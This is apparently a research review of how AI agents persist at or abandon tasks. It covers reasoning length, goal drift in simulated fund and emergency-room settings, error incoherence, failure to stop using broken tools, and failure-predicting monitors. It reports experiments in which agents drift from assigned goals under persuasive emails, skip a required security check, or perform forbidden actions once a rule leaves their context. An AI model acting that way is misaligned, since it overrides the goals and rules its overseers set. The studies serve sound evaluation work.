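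Wang explains the difference with a stopping rule like the one in economics, which weighs the benefit of continuing against the drawbacks. Extra thought takes a person time and causes fatigue, while a model may have learned to write long answers because training rewarded them. The rule may therefore assign more benefit to continuing for models than for people, or models may have less reason to stop. To test whether the extra reasoning helps, Wang proposes giving the same model randomly chosen token budgets for the same problem and measuring how often it succeeds. If accuracy stopped rising while the reasoning kept getting longer, the extra tokens would be of little use.

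These results seem to conflict with *The Illusion of Thinking*, especially since both studies tested DeepSeek-R1. The model failed 237 of the 298 visual puzzles that Wang could score, yet it generally wrote more when it failed. The results may differ because the answer to a visual puzzle is only a small grid, while a large Tower of Hanoi requires thousands of moves. But Shojaee and colleagues also saw reasoning shrink on puzzles with much shorter solutions, so answer length can't be the whole explanation.

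### Dropping a good idea too soon

A long answer may consist of many short attempts. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that most wrong answers from the reasoning models it tested contained at least one correct line of thought that the model had abandoned, a pattern it calls "underthinking". A model that does this keeps working on the problem but doesn't stay with any approach long enough.

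According to the summary in *The Deterministic Horizon*, wrong answers contained 225% more tokens than correct ones and 418% more switches between lines of thought, so the model spent roughly a third fewer tokens on each line of thought in wrong answers. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found that premature switching became more common as mathematics problems got harder.

But switching approaches is sensible when the current one isn't working, and a model that doesn't understand a problem may try many because none works. To distinguish this from giving up too early, researchers have to check whether the abandoned approaches would have led to the answer.

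Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, identified promising lines of thought by making models continue them. They divided each answer into lines of thought, using phrases such as "alternatively" and sudden rises in the model's uncertainty about its next word. They then gave the model the problem and one line of thought, and blocked words such as "wait" and "but" so that it would continue that line. If it reached the correct answer, they counted the line as promising. Finally, they trained the model to prefer the completed solution over what it had originally written after switching to another line of thought.

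They tested the method on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of programming problems. The table shows the average change for each model.

| Model | Tokens used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −30.0% | +1.85 points |
| Qwen3 8B | −34.5% | +4.00 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | −19.3% | +2.30 points |
| Qwen3 32B | −20.4% | +2.93 points |

Although the training used only mathematics, accuracy on the programming problems rose by 2.9 to 11.4 points, and the models used 16% to 24% fewer tokens. Persisting longer with one idea can therefore shorten the whole answer, because the model doesn't use tokens on ideas it would soon abandon.

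Premature switching may not explain all of the improvement. The training examples rewarded continuations that reached the correct answer, so the models may also have learned to solve the problems better. In the test for promising ideas, the model could see the original problem and might have solved it without help from the abandoned idea. Peng and colleagues could check this by giving the model the same problem with no line of thought, or with an unhelpful one, and comparing how often it succeeded.

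## Holding on to the assigned goal over a long run

An agent can work until its budget runs out and still abandon its assigned task by switching to a different goal. Researchers call this goal drift. It differs from low goal-directedness, where a model pursues the right goal with only part of its ability. A drifting agent may be working as hard as it can, so counting its steps or hours won't reveal the drift.

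### A simulated investment fund

To measure drift, experimenters need a task in which each action clearly serves one goal or another. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) built a simulated stock market where the agent manages a portfolio at a fictional firm, Apex Capital. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context, tells it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. At each step, which represents one quarter, the agent receives new prices and uses tools to buy and sell. Every stock serves only one of the two goals, so the researchers can judge the agent by its trades rather than by what it says about itself.

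The simulation then puts pressure on the agent in four ways:

- News articles describe the fund struggling or its competitors succeeding.
- Emails from employees and investors complain about the fund's direction.
- Colleagues ask distracting technical questions about unrelated subjects.
- Once the agent has started to drift, favourable news articles praise the new strategy.

None of these messages includes an instruction to change the agent's goal. While designing them, Arike and colleagues found that blunt demands worked less well than appeals to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. For example, the sender of an email might argue that the agent could help pension funds by paying more attention to profit.

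In another version, called goal switching, the agent's own earlier work draws it away from its main goal. The system prompt makes low emissions the main goal but tells the agent to pursue profit first, until the fund reaches a certain size, such as $5 billion. The agent has to look up the fund's value, notice that it has reached the target and return to the main goal. The fund reaches the target at a preset time, regardless of how well the agent trades. A third version combines the two by adding pressure to keep pursuing profit after the switch.

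### Scoring drift

Arike and colleagues compare each test run with a baseline run, in which the same agent has the same goal but no pressure and no existing portfolio. Let φ be the share of the available money that the agent invests in stocks that serve its main goal. Then

drift through actions = φ_baseline − φ_test

In the paper's example, the agent invests 80% of its money in aligned stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, so the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The subtraction excludes the 20% that the agent didn't put in aligned stocks even without pressure.

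After a goal switch, an agent can also drift by leaving its old investments alone. Let ψ be the share of the final portfolio that is still in stocks that served only the temporary goal. Then

drift through inaction = ψ_test − ψ_baseline

Suppose an agent puts all its new money into low-emission companies but keeps its old oil stocks. Those stocks make up 45% of its final portfolio, compared with 5% in the baseline run. The agent scores 0 for actions and 0.40 for inaction. Keeping the stocks violated the system prompt's instruction to sell high-emission stocks after the switch.

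Both scores run from 0 to 1, and any difference in the right direction counts as 0, so chance alone can produce a small positive average. If the aligned share were 10 points above the baseline in half the runs and 10 points below it in the other half, the average score would be 0.05 even though the pressure had no overall effect.

### Four models from 2024

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds per setting. All four drifted under pressure when the prompt simply stated the goal. Their drift scores for actions ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted more from the profit goal than the two smaller ones, scoring above 0.9 compared with between 0.5 and 0.6.

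A stronger prompt nearly eliminated this drift. It told the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" and that it should spend its whole budget on profit and ignore emissions. The two more capable models showed the larger relative improvement, so they could stick to the goal but didn't with the plain prompt. They may have treated the complaints as evidence of what the fund's investors wanted, which a real fund manager could reasonably consider.

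Goal switching was harder, even with the strong prompt, and the models ranked differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through actions in 240 runs. It drifted only slightly through inaction, although the longest temporary phase lasted 64 quarters and filled more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 quarters, without any added pressure. The models drifted more the longer they had pursued the temporary goal.

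Models consistently drifted more through inaction than through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, almost always bought the right stocks after the switch when there was no added pressure, but it kept more of the wrong ones the longer the temporary phase had lasted.

### Copying earlier behaviour

When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, most of the agents' drift disappeared. The instructions were just as far back in the context, so that distance wasn't the main cause of the drift.

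They then tested whether agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. They kept the messages to the agent but replaced everything it had done in the temporary phase with random strings. An agent that only copied its context would produce nonsense and fail to trade. The agents drifted more as the number of random examples grew, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be the most affected. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

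Copying would explain why goal switching was harder than resisting emails. An agent that starts with the right purchases can ignore the emails by repeating what it did last quarter, but after a goal switch, repetition keeps it on the wrong goal. A test in which the right action never changes therefore can't show whether an agent is committed to its goal or only repeating itself.

In a third experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini each continued runs that the other had begun. GPT-4o mini drifted less than when it continued its own runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed drift through actions for the first time. Again, most individual differences weren't significant, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did much better overall.

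### Newer models in the same simulation

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the stock-trading test on newer models. They used a simpler score without a baseline:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned investment − misaligned investment) / total budget

An agent with 80% of its budget in aligned stocks and 20% in misaligned ones scores 0.2, and an agent with a 60/40 split scores 0.4. The score measures the agent's holdings at each step, not the total of its past purchases, so an agent that corrects itself can return to 0.

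Over 30 quarters of pressure to abandon the profit goal, GPT-4o mini drifted, but all the newer models showed no drift or almost none. Menon and colleagues used a prompt even more explicit than the earlier strong one and left out the distracting questions. The strong prompt had already nearly eliminated drift in the 2024 models, so this test shows that the newer models are steadier than GPT-4o mini, but not how much they improved on the best 2024 models.

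The newer models did worse when they had to continue another model's run. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini manage the fund for 30 quarters, during which it drifted from its goal, then gave the full record to another model to manage the next ten quarters. They also tested a version with a goal switch, in which GPT-4o mini managed the fund for 32 quarters with low emissions as the goal and for ten more after the goal returned to profit, before the other model took over.

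In a separate test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt to assign low emissions instead, without announcing the change, and each model continued its own run.

| Model | Returned to the goal after a takeover | Returned after a goal switch and takeover | Adopted the rewritten goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | Not reliably | Yes |
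| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Not reliably | Not reliably | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Not reliably | Not reliably | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Not reliably | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not reliably | Not reliably | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | Not reliably | No |

GPT-5.1 was the most consistent. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning usually drifted even further from the goal after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 detect the rewritten goal, but the model still didn't reliably recover from another agent's drift.

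After the 32-quarter goal switch and takeover, most of the models typically named profit as the current goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but didn't sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Claude 3.5 Haiku had shown much the same pattern in the older tests. Asking an agent to state its goal is therefore a weak check on whether the agent is fully acting on that goal.

Misunderstanding may explain some of this. In the takeover test, GPT-5-mini fell short when the prompt didn't say that the budget included stocks the fund already held, but followed the goal perfectly when it did. Most other models improved slightly or not at all with this clarification.

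Menon and colleagues also checked whether steadier models give more weight to the system prompt. They gave models a system prompt that assigned profit as the goal, then a user message that asked for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini obeyed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B obeyed it the next most often, even though it had drifted in many of the other tests. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, even though they had readily followed the rewritten system prompt. Obedience to the system prompt therefore predicted drift poorly.

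### Hospitals, code and games

Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room to see whether the results held in another setting. The agent has to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages from the administration and the deaths of critically ill patients push it to treat the sickest first. The score is the share of possible ordering mistakes that the queue contains. For example, two insured and two uninsured patients form four pairs in which the uninsured patient could wrongly be ahead. If this happens in one pair, the score is 0.25.

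Most of the newer models resisted the pressure, but Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and, unexpectedly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning did not. When models took over a drifting run, only Qwen3-235B kept drifting noticeably, so they recovered much better here than in the stock market test. Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they ran only five seeds per setting. This test also shows that drift isn't always a fault in the ordinary sense, because an agent may abandon this goal to save lives.

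A model's values can matter more than its general steadiness. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in a row and a standing rule that favoured one value over another. Comments in the code contained arguments against the rule. GPT-5 mini had been one of the steadiest models in the stock market, but when the rule was to skip a repeated security check to save time, it complied at first and then broke the rule in every run by the ninth request. It showed no such drift when the rule required the check and the comments favoured speed.

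Claude Haiku 4.5 also drifted towards security or privacy in two of the three pairs of values. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, because its clearest drift was away from privacy. Violations tended to increase over the run, especially under pressure. But each new request also brought more comments, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a longer run from the effect of more persuasion.

An agent may also lose its instructions when the harness compresses a long history into a summary. *Governance Decay* (2026) tested seven model families and found that agents that had refused a forbidden action while the rule was in context would perform it after the summary left the rule out. These agents broke the rule because the harness had removed it, though from the outside this looks like drift.

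Without competing pressure, recent agents rarely lose track of their goal. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on building three-dimensional browser games from an empty folder. The models' median build times ranged from 2.6 to 7.9 hours, and in the development logs the agents seldom lost track of the game they had been asked to build. The best agent still met less than two-thirds of the functional requirements, so most of the failures must have had causes other than forgetting the goal. The agents also worked from a detailed specification and a written plan, which probably helped them keep to it.

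### Consistent and inconsistent errors

These experiments follow an agent through a single run. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) instead ran a model on the same task many times and checked whether it failed the same way each time. They wanted to know whether more capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving like a "hot mess" that pursues no goal at all.

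They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from run to run. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

error-incoherence = variance / error

For coding tasks, a result is 1 if the program passes a test and 0 if it fails. If a model passes with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). The table lists these values for three models on a single test.

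| Runs passed | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 3 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 30% |
| 8 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

The best model makes the fewest errors, but most of its error comes from inconsistency. Between the last two rows, variance falls slightly, from 0.21 to 0.16, while squared bias falls almost to zero. On a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so it has to rise as the model improves.

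Over many tests, error-incoherence also depends on how the failures are distributed. A model that always passes half the tests and always fails the other half has an error-incoherence of 0%. A model that passes each test half the time has the same error, but its error-incoherence is 50%. The measure therefore reflects both how a model fails and how often it succeeds, without separating the two.

### Size, difficulty and length of reasoning

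Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in summer 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and open Qwen3 models of several sizes. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a logarithmic version of the split.

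In every setting, errors became more inconsistent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Part of the reason is that models reason longer on harder questions. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into those with longer reasoning than usual and those with shorter. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence for all the models except Claude Sonnet 4. A model that produces a long answer on its own may be struggling, while a larger budget may give it room to correct mistakes. Averaging several answers to the same question also made o4-mini more consistent, but an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file usually can't undo that and average several attempts.

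Among the Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose as size increased, but the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably.

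The paper's revised summary, published in February 2026, describes an "inconsistent relationship" between a model's intelligence and the incoherence of its errors. In an online reply to critics, co-author Sohl-Dickstein called the effect of size complex and the effect of length "extremely robust".

### Does inconsistency mean that a model has no goal?

Critics of the paper mostly object to the inference that a model with inconsistent errors lacks goals. In a forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is inconsistent, but it makes so few errors that it could still pursue a goal very effectively. RobertM also points out that bias can come from inability. The smallest models in the curved-surface experiment missed their target because they couldn't follow the path, not because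 they were pursuing a different target.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that the measure describes only what errors look like when they happen. If an AI system pursues a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, high error-incoherence would suggest that the goal differs between copies of the system and over time, which would make it less dangerous. This claim is narrower than the claim that capable models lack goals, and it depends on whether results from multiple-choice questions also hold for much more capable agents.

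Even the claim that larger models are sometimes less coherent depends on the measure. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found that the logarithmic version of error-incoherence gives strange results for multiple-choice questions. A model that picks the right answer eight times out of nine gets the maximum score of 1, because the formula counts all of a model's mistakes as variance when its most common answer is right. A model that picks the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once gets 0.125.

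Over a set of questions, the score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose two models answer ten questions ten times each:

- The weaker model's most common answer is right on two questions and wrong on eight, and it gives that answer seven times out of ten. On the eight questions, it never gives the right answer. It departs from its usual answer 30 times and is wrong 86 times, so it scores about 35%.
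- The stronger model's most common answer is right on nine questions and wrong on one, and it gives that answer nine times out of ten. On the one question, it never gives the right answer. It departs from its usual answer 10 times and is wrong 19 times, so it scores about 53%.

The stronger model changes its answer a third as often but scores as less coherent. Graham and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the data on the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions. Error-incoherence was higher in the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than in the smallest. But four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree, were lower in the largest model in each of the three families. Larger models were more consistent overall, even where a greater share of their errors was inconsistent.

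A model with stable goals can also vary its answers for good reasons, such as when a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference, as Graham and colleagues point out. A commenter on RobertM's post adds that the best strategy in some games is to act at random, so a perfect player would look incoherent. When Graham and colleagues asked 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models 175 clear questions, mostly about important matters, the models rarely contradicted themselves. Depending on the model, all 20 answers to a question took the same position for 71% to 94% of the questions. The models gave short answers without tools, so these results don't show how consistent the models would be over hours of work.

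The effect of reasoning length may also have another explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that for many questions, a long argument can support more of the possible answers than a short one. Longer reasoning would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model answered them.

An agent can also have high goal drift and low error-incoherence, or the reverse. By the ninth request, GPT-5 mini broke the rule about security checks in every run. That is severe drift, but it would count as bias in the bias-variance split because it happened every time. An agent that pursues the right goal throughout but makes a different careless mistake in each run would have high variance and no drift. After the criticism, one of the paper's authors acknowledged that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and said the paper had studied consistency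 between runs, not whether errors within a run are related.

Another forum post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, proposes a way to connect the two. It predicts that many inconsistent errors in long runs happen because the agent has lost track of information it read much earlier, although its values haven't changed. Researchers could test this by taking failed runs and repeating the relevant information just before the bad decision. If the agent then chose correctly, it had lost track of the goal, and if it still made the same mistake, the error would have another cause.

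## Continuing when further effort is useless

An agent that works until its budget runs out may be persisting at its goal, or it may just have failed to stop, sometimes because of a flaw in its harness. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports a scan of 6,549 agent projects that found 74 potential cases of loops without a limit. In one, the software kept prompting the model for a plan until it could parse one, so the loop could run forever if the model repeated the same formatting mistake.

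In other cases, the model itself keeps repeating actions that don't work. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. In 13 of them, the agent repeated invalid actions despite explicit feedback that they had failed.

Whether longer runs are more successful also depends on which runs are compared. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of 9,374 runs by coding agents. In that study, any one agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, but when different agents attempted the same task, the successful runs were often the longer ones.

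### A search tool that stops working

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested whether agents stop when they can see that a tool isn't helping. Each question required combining two facts and came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained those facts. An agent had eight actions, and could use each one to search the paragraphs, look up a keyword or give its final answer.

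The researchers made the tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. In one condition, every result failed. In three others, the tool recovered after one, two or three failures. In the fifth, it failed from the third result onwards, and in the sixth it always worked. An agent that always left early would do badly in some of these conditions, and so would one that never left.

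At each step, Zhang and colleagues recorded three things:

- **Judgement:** They copied the conversation and asked the model, in the copy, whether the latest result was useful or useless. The agent never saw this exchange, so it couldn't affect the run.
- **Beliefs:** In another copy, the model estimated its chances of success if it continued and if it answered immediately.
- **Action:** They recorded what the agent did next in the real run.

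The agents called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most of the models also recognised a paragraph with a needed fact as useful at least 77% of the time when they first saw it, so they weren't just calling everything useless. Yet after five results in a row that they had judged useless, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B, for example, answered 1 of 292. On the remaining questions, these five agents searched until the budget ran out.

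Stopping would often have helped. When the harness made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer after five useless results, it answered 114 of 284 questions correctly using only what it remembered from training. When allowed to continue, it answered only one of them. The three smallest models succeeded 15% to 17% of the time when they answered at that point, and at most 7% of the time when they continued.

Optimism about further searches doesn't explain this well. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances of success if it kept searching, but Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chances if it answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B estimated that answering was the better choice at 595 decision points, but answered at only 32 of them.

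A more charitable explanation is that the agents had no clear reason to stop. The basic prompt left out the limit of eight actions and the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong. The agents might also have assumed they weren't allowed to answer from memory. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried prompts that included the missing information.

### Comparing decisions at the same step

To compare these prompts, the researchers needed to know why an agent stopped. If a tool fails from the start, an agent that has seen five failures has also taken five steps. An agent that always answers at its sixth action would therefore seem to respond to the failures even if it ignored them. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing decisions at the same step after different histories:

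Δ = P(answer, if every result so far looked useless) − P(answer, if the latest result looked useless but an earlier one looked useful)

Suppose an agent has seen five results. It answers in 40% of runs where all five looked useless, and in 10% of runs where the latest looked useless but an earlier one looked useful. Δ is the difference, +0.30.

A positive Δ means the agent is more likely to stop after many useless results. An agent that stops at a fixed step or waits for the deadline gets zero, because the two histories are compared at the same step. A negative Δ means the agent is more likely to answer if it found something useful earlier. That can be sensible, but it also means that repeated failure isn't what makes the agent stop.

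The published figures average Δ over decisions made after three to six results. They leave out the final action, when an agent must answer or fail.

| What changed | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (basic prompt) | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Permission and a stated budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
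| Permission and a stated stopping rule | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Permission, a stated budget and a price per search | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Enforced stopping rule | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

With the basic prompt, Δ was negative for all four models. Zhang and colleagues checked whether this was only because agents answer once they have useful evidence. After they separated out that effect statistically, each additional useless result still lowered the three smallest models' chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points. Under the enforced rule, each one raised that chance by 15 to 17 points. A repeat on 300 new questions gave similar values of Δ.

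### Telling an agent to stop and making it stop

Permission to answer from memory made little difference to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With that permission, Qwen3-8B stopped sooner, but often too early. When the tool would have started working again after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

Telling the three smallest models their budget made them answer, but mostly on the last action it allowed. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget, these models answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. The models made roughly twice as many searches with a failing tool and were no more successful.

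The agents had instructions to answer after five useless results in a row. Only Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed this rule, and only partly. In a further test, the researchers showed the three smallest models a running count of the results they had judged useless. The count didn't make them stop, so losing track of the failures wasn't the main problem.

Under the enforced rule, the harness removed the search tools after five results in a row were judged useless, so the agent could only answer. This rule makes a positive Δ almost certain, so the change in success rate is more informative. Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate over the six conditions rose from 50% to 60%. When the tool never worked, its success rate rose from 0% to 38%. A simple program that counted the words a result shared with the question worked about as well as the smaller models' own judgements,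 so the rule doesn't need a sophisticated judge.

The prompts affected behavior in ways that success rates alone would not have shown. Qwen3-32B scored 58% with a stated budget and 57% with the enforced rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best when told that each search carried a small penalty, scoring 66%, compared with 61% under the enforced rule on the same questions. But with the penalty it answered almost every question regardless of the evidence, and those runs also benefited from a fix for formatting errors.

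The enforced rule can also make an agent give up too early. In an additional test, the tool recovered after five failures, just after the agent had lost access to it under the rule, and Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41% to 20%. The right number of failures to tolerate depends on how likely the tool is to recover, as the stopping rule from economics suggests.

Agents might keep searching because their only alternative is to answer from memory, without evidence. To test this, Zhang and colleagues added a backup search tool that always worked and told the agents to use it if the first one wasn't useful. When the first tool never worked, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B typically switched after one useless result, so reluctance to answer from memory explains much of the problem for some models. But Llama-3.1-8B tended to stay with the broken tool even though a working one was available. It had switched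 on only 17% of questions by its fourth action, and it answered only 5% correctly.

### Larger models and reasoning

Qwen3-32B, the largest open model in the study, answered only 19 of 284 questions after five useless tool results. Turning on its reasoning mode raised the share of questions it answered when the tool never worked from 11% to 97%. But in this mode it also answered too soon when the tool failed only twice before recovering, giving an answer before any real result on 47% of questions.

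Without help, only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence. Zhang and colleagues hadn't saved most of Sonnet 5's judgements, so they compared runs where the tool failed from the start with those where it failed from the third result onwards. At the same step, Sonnet 5 was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start (95% confidence interval 5 to 18). For Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference was −2 points.

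When the tool never worked, Sonnet 5 answered 69 of 100 questions and got 40 right. Haiku 4.5 got none right because it almost never answered. Measured by searches, Haiku 4.5 was more persistent, but Sonnet 5 did better by giving up on the tool. Sonnet 5 still often continued too long, using its whole budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule had made it stop in a separate run.

### Staying with an option that no longer pays

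Agents can also be slow to leave an option that used to work. In *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), three models played a 250-round game. In each round, the model chose one of two planets and won or lost 100 coins.

At first, one planet gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. Later, the odds could become equal or swap. The odds changed once at least seven of the model's last ten choices matched the target planet, or after 16 rounds if that didn't happen. In one version the changes followed a fixed order, and in the other the next set of odds was random. The prompt included a warning that the better planet might change several times.

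All three models repeated a winning choice more than 93% of the time. They differed much more in how they responded to losses.

| Player and order of changes | Switched after a loss | Rounds spent on the old best planet | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 136 |
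| GPT-5.2, fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2, random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 131 |
| People, for reference | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

Switching after every loss would be a mistake, since even the better planet loses a fifth of the time. But DeepSeek-V3.2 barely responded to losses. To find out why, Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning model to the choices. In the fixed order, DeepSeek-V3.2's estimated learning rate was 0.42 after a win and 0.03 after a loss. Gemini 3 Flash learned about equally from wins and losses, but it chose whichever planet seemed better so consistently that even a small difference was enough to keep it on that planet. GPT-5.2 learned somewhat less from losses than from wins, and also chose very consistently.

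In the random order, the models stayed longer with the old planet but won more often. Wang and colleagues conclude that a good total can hide rigid behaviour. Their measure may exaggerate the rigidity, because in the random order the next unequal odds favour the same planet as the last ones about a quarter of the time. Staying with that planet is then correct, but the published definition would still count those rounds as sticking with the old option. The fixed order doesn't have this problem, and all three models stayed longer than people there too.

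The models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing before choosing. An agent that reviews its results before acting might adapt faster.

### Recognising a failing run in time

An agent that acts on its judgement still needs to recognise failure early enough to save effort, and *BAGEN* found that models usually don't. In runs that eventually failed, models that had used 60% of the budget still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time, and they warned of failure only in the last fifth of the run. Task success correlated only weakly with the quality of these forecasts, at about 0.35.

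Studies of early warning usually report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect warning signal gives 1.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on difficult research questions, most of which required searching the web. The models stated their confidence at every step, and the researchers also measured how uncertain each model was about its next word. Halfway through a run, neither kind of signal had an average AUROC above 0.60, and after 90% of the run, all signals were still below 0.70. The AUROC of stated confidence then rose to 0.85 at the final step.

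The main confidence question was about whether the next search would turn up something relevant, not whether the run would succeed. But Li and colleagues also tried two versions about the final answer on one model, and found the same late jump.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing approach, since low confidence in an approach is a poor predictor of the outcome if the agent is about to abandon it. On BrowseComp, one of the research benchmarks, agents changed approach at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. For one model on the hardest BrowseComp questions, the AUROC was 0.49 just before the last change and 0.74 five steps after it.

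Larger models weren't consistently better at this. Kimi K2.6, the largest and most successful of the five, had the best score at the halfway point, 0.67. But DeepSeek-V3.2, the second most successful, had the worst, 0.56.

### A separate model that watches the agent

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a more useful early signal in coding. They leave the agent unchanged and train a small separate model on completed runs with known outcomes. At steps 5, 8, 11 and so on of a new run, this model checks the agent's last three actions and their results, and stops the run if it estimates a high enough risk of failure.

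At step 5, the monitor's AUROC was about 0.64 for runs by GPT-5.6 Luna. Before training, it had been no better than chance. This is higher than the 0.60 that Li and colleagues found halfway through a run, but not by much, and the two studies differ in ways that could explain it:

- Liang and colleagues trained a monitor on thousands of past runs, while Li and colleagues used the agents' own confidence and uncertainty. When Li and colleagues had another model watch for repeated failed searches, its AUROC at the halfway point was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's stated confidence.
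- Coding agents change files as they work, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. A web search leaves nothing behind. On command-line tasks, Li and colleagues found fewer changes of direction and halfway AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 for stated confidence.

A weak signal can still save money if the monitor is cheap and acts only when it is fairly sure. Let g be the share of running costs that early stopping saves, m the price of monitoring as a share of those costs, and r the share of successful runs that the monitor stops by mistake. Then

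cost per solved task, relative to no monitoring = (1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

Monitoring lowers the cost per solved task when the share of running costs it saves (g) is greater than the share it uses (m) plus the share of successful runs it stops (r). If a monitor saves 10% of running costs, uses 2% and stops 5% of successful runs, the cost per solved task is 0.92 / 0.95 of what it would be without the monitor, or about 3% lower.

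Liang and colleagues tested the monitor by replaying completed runs on two sets of software repairs, SWE-bench Verified and the costlier SWE-bench Pro.

| Agent and benchmark | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs kept | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Verified | 5.0% | 99.0% | −4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Pro | 43.5% | 72.2% | −24.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Verified | 0.0% | 100.0% | +0.2% |
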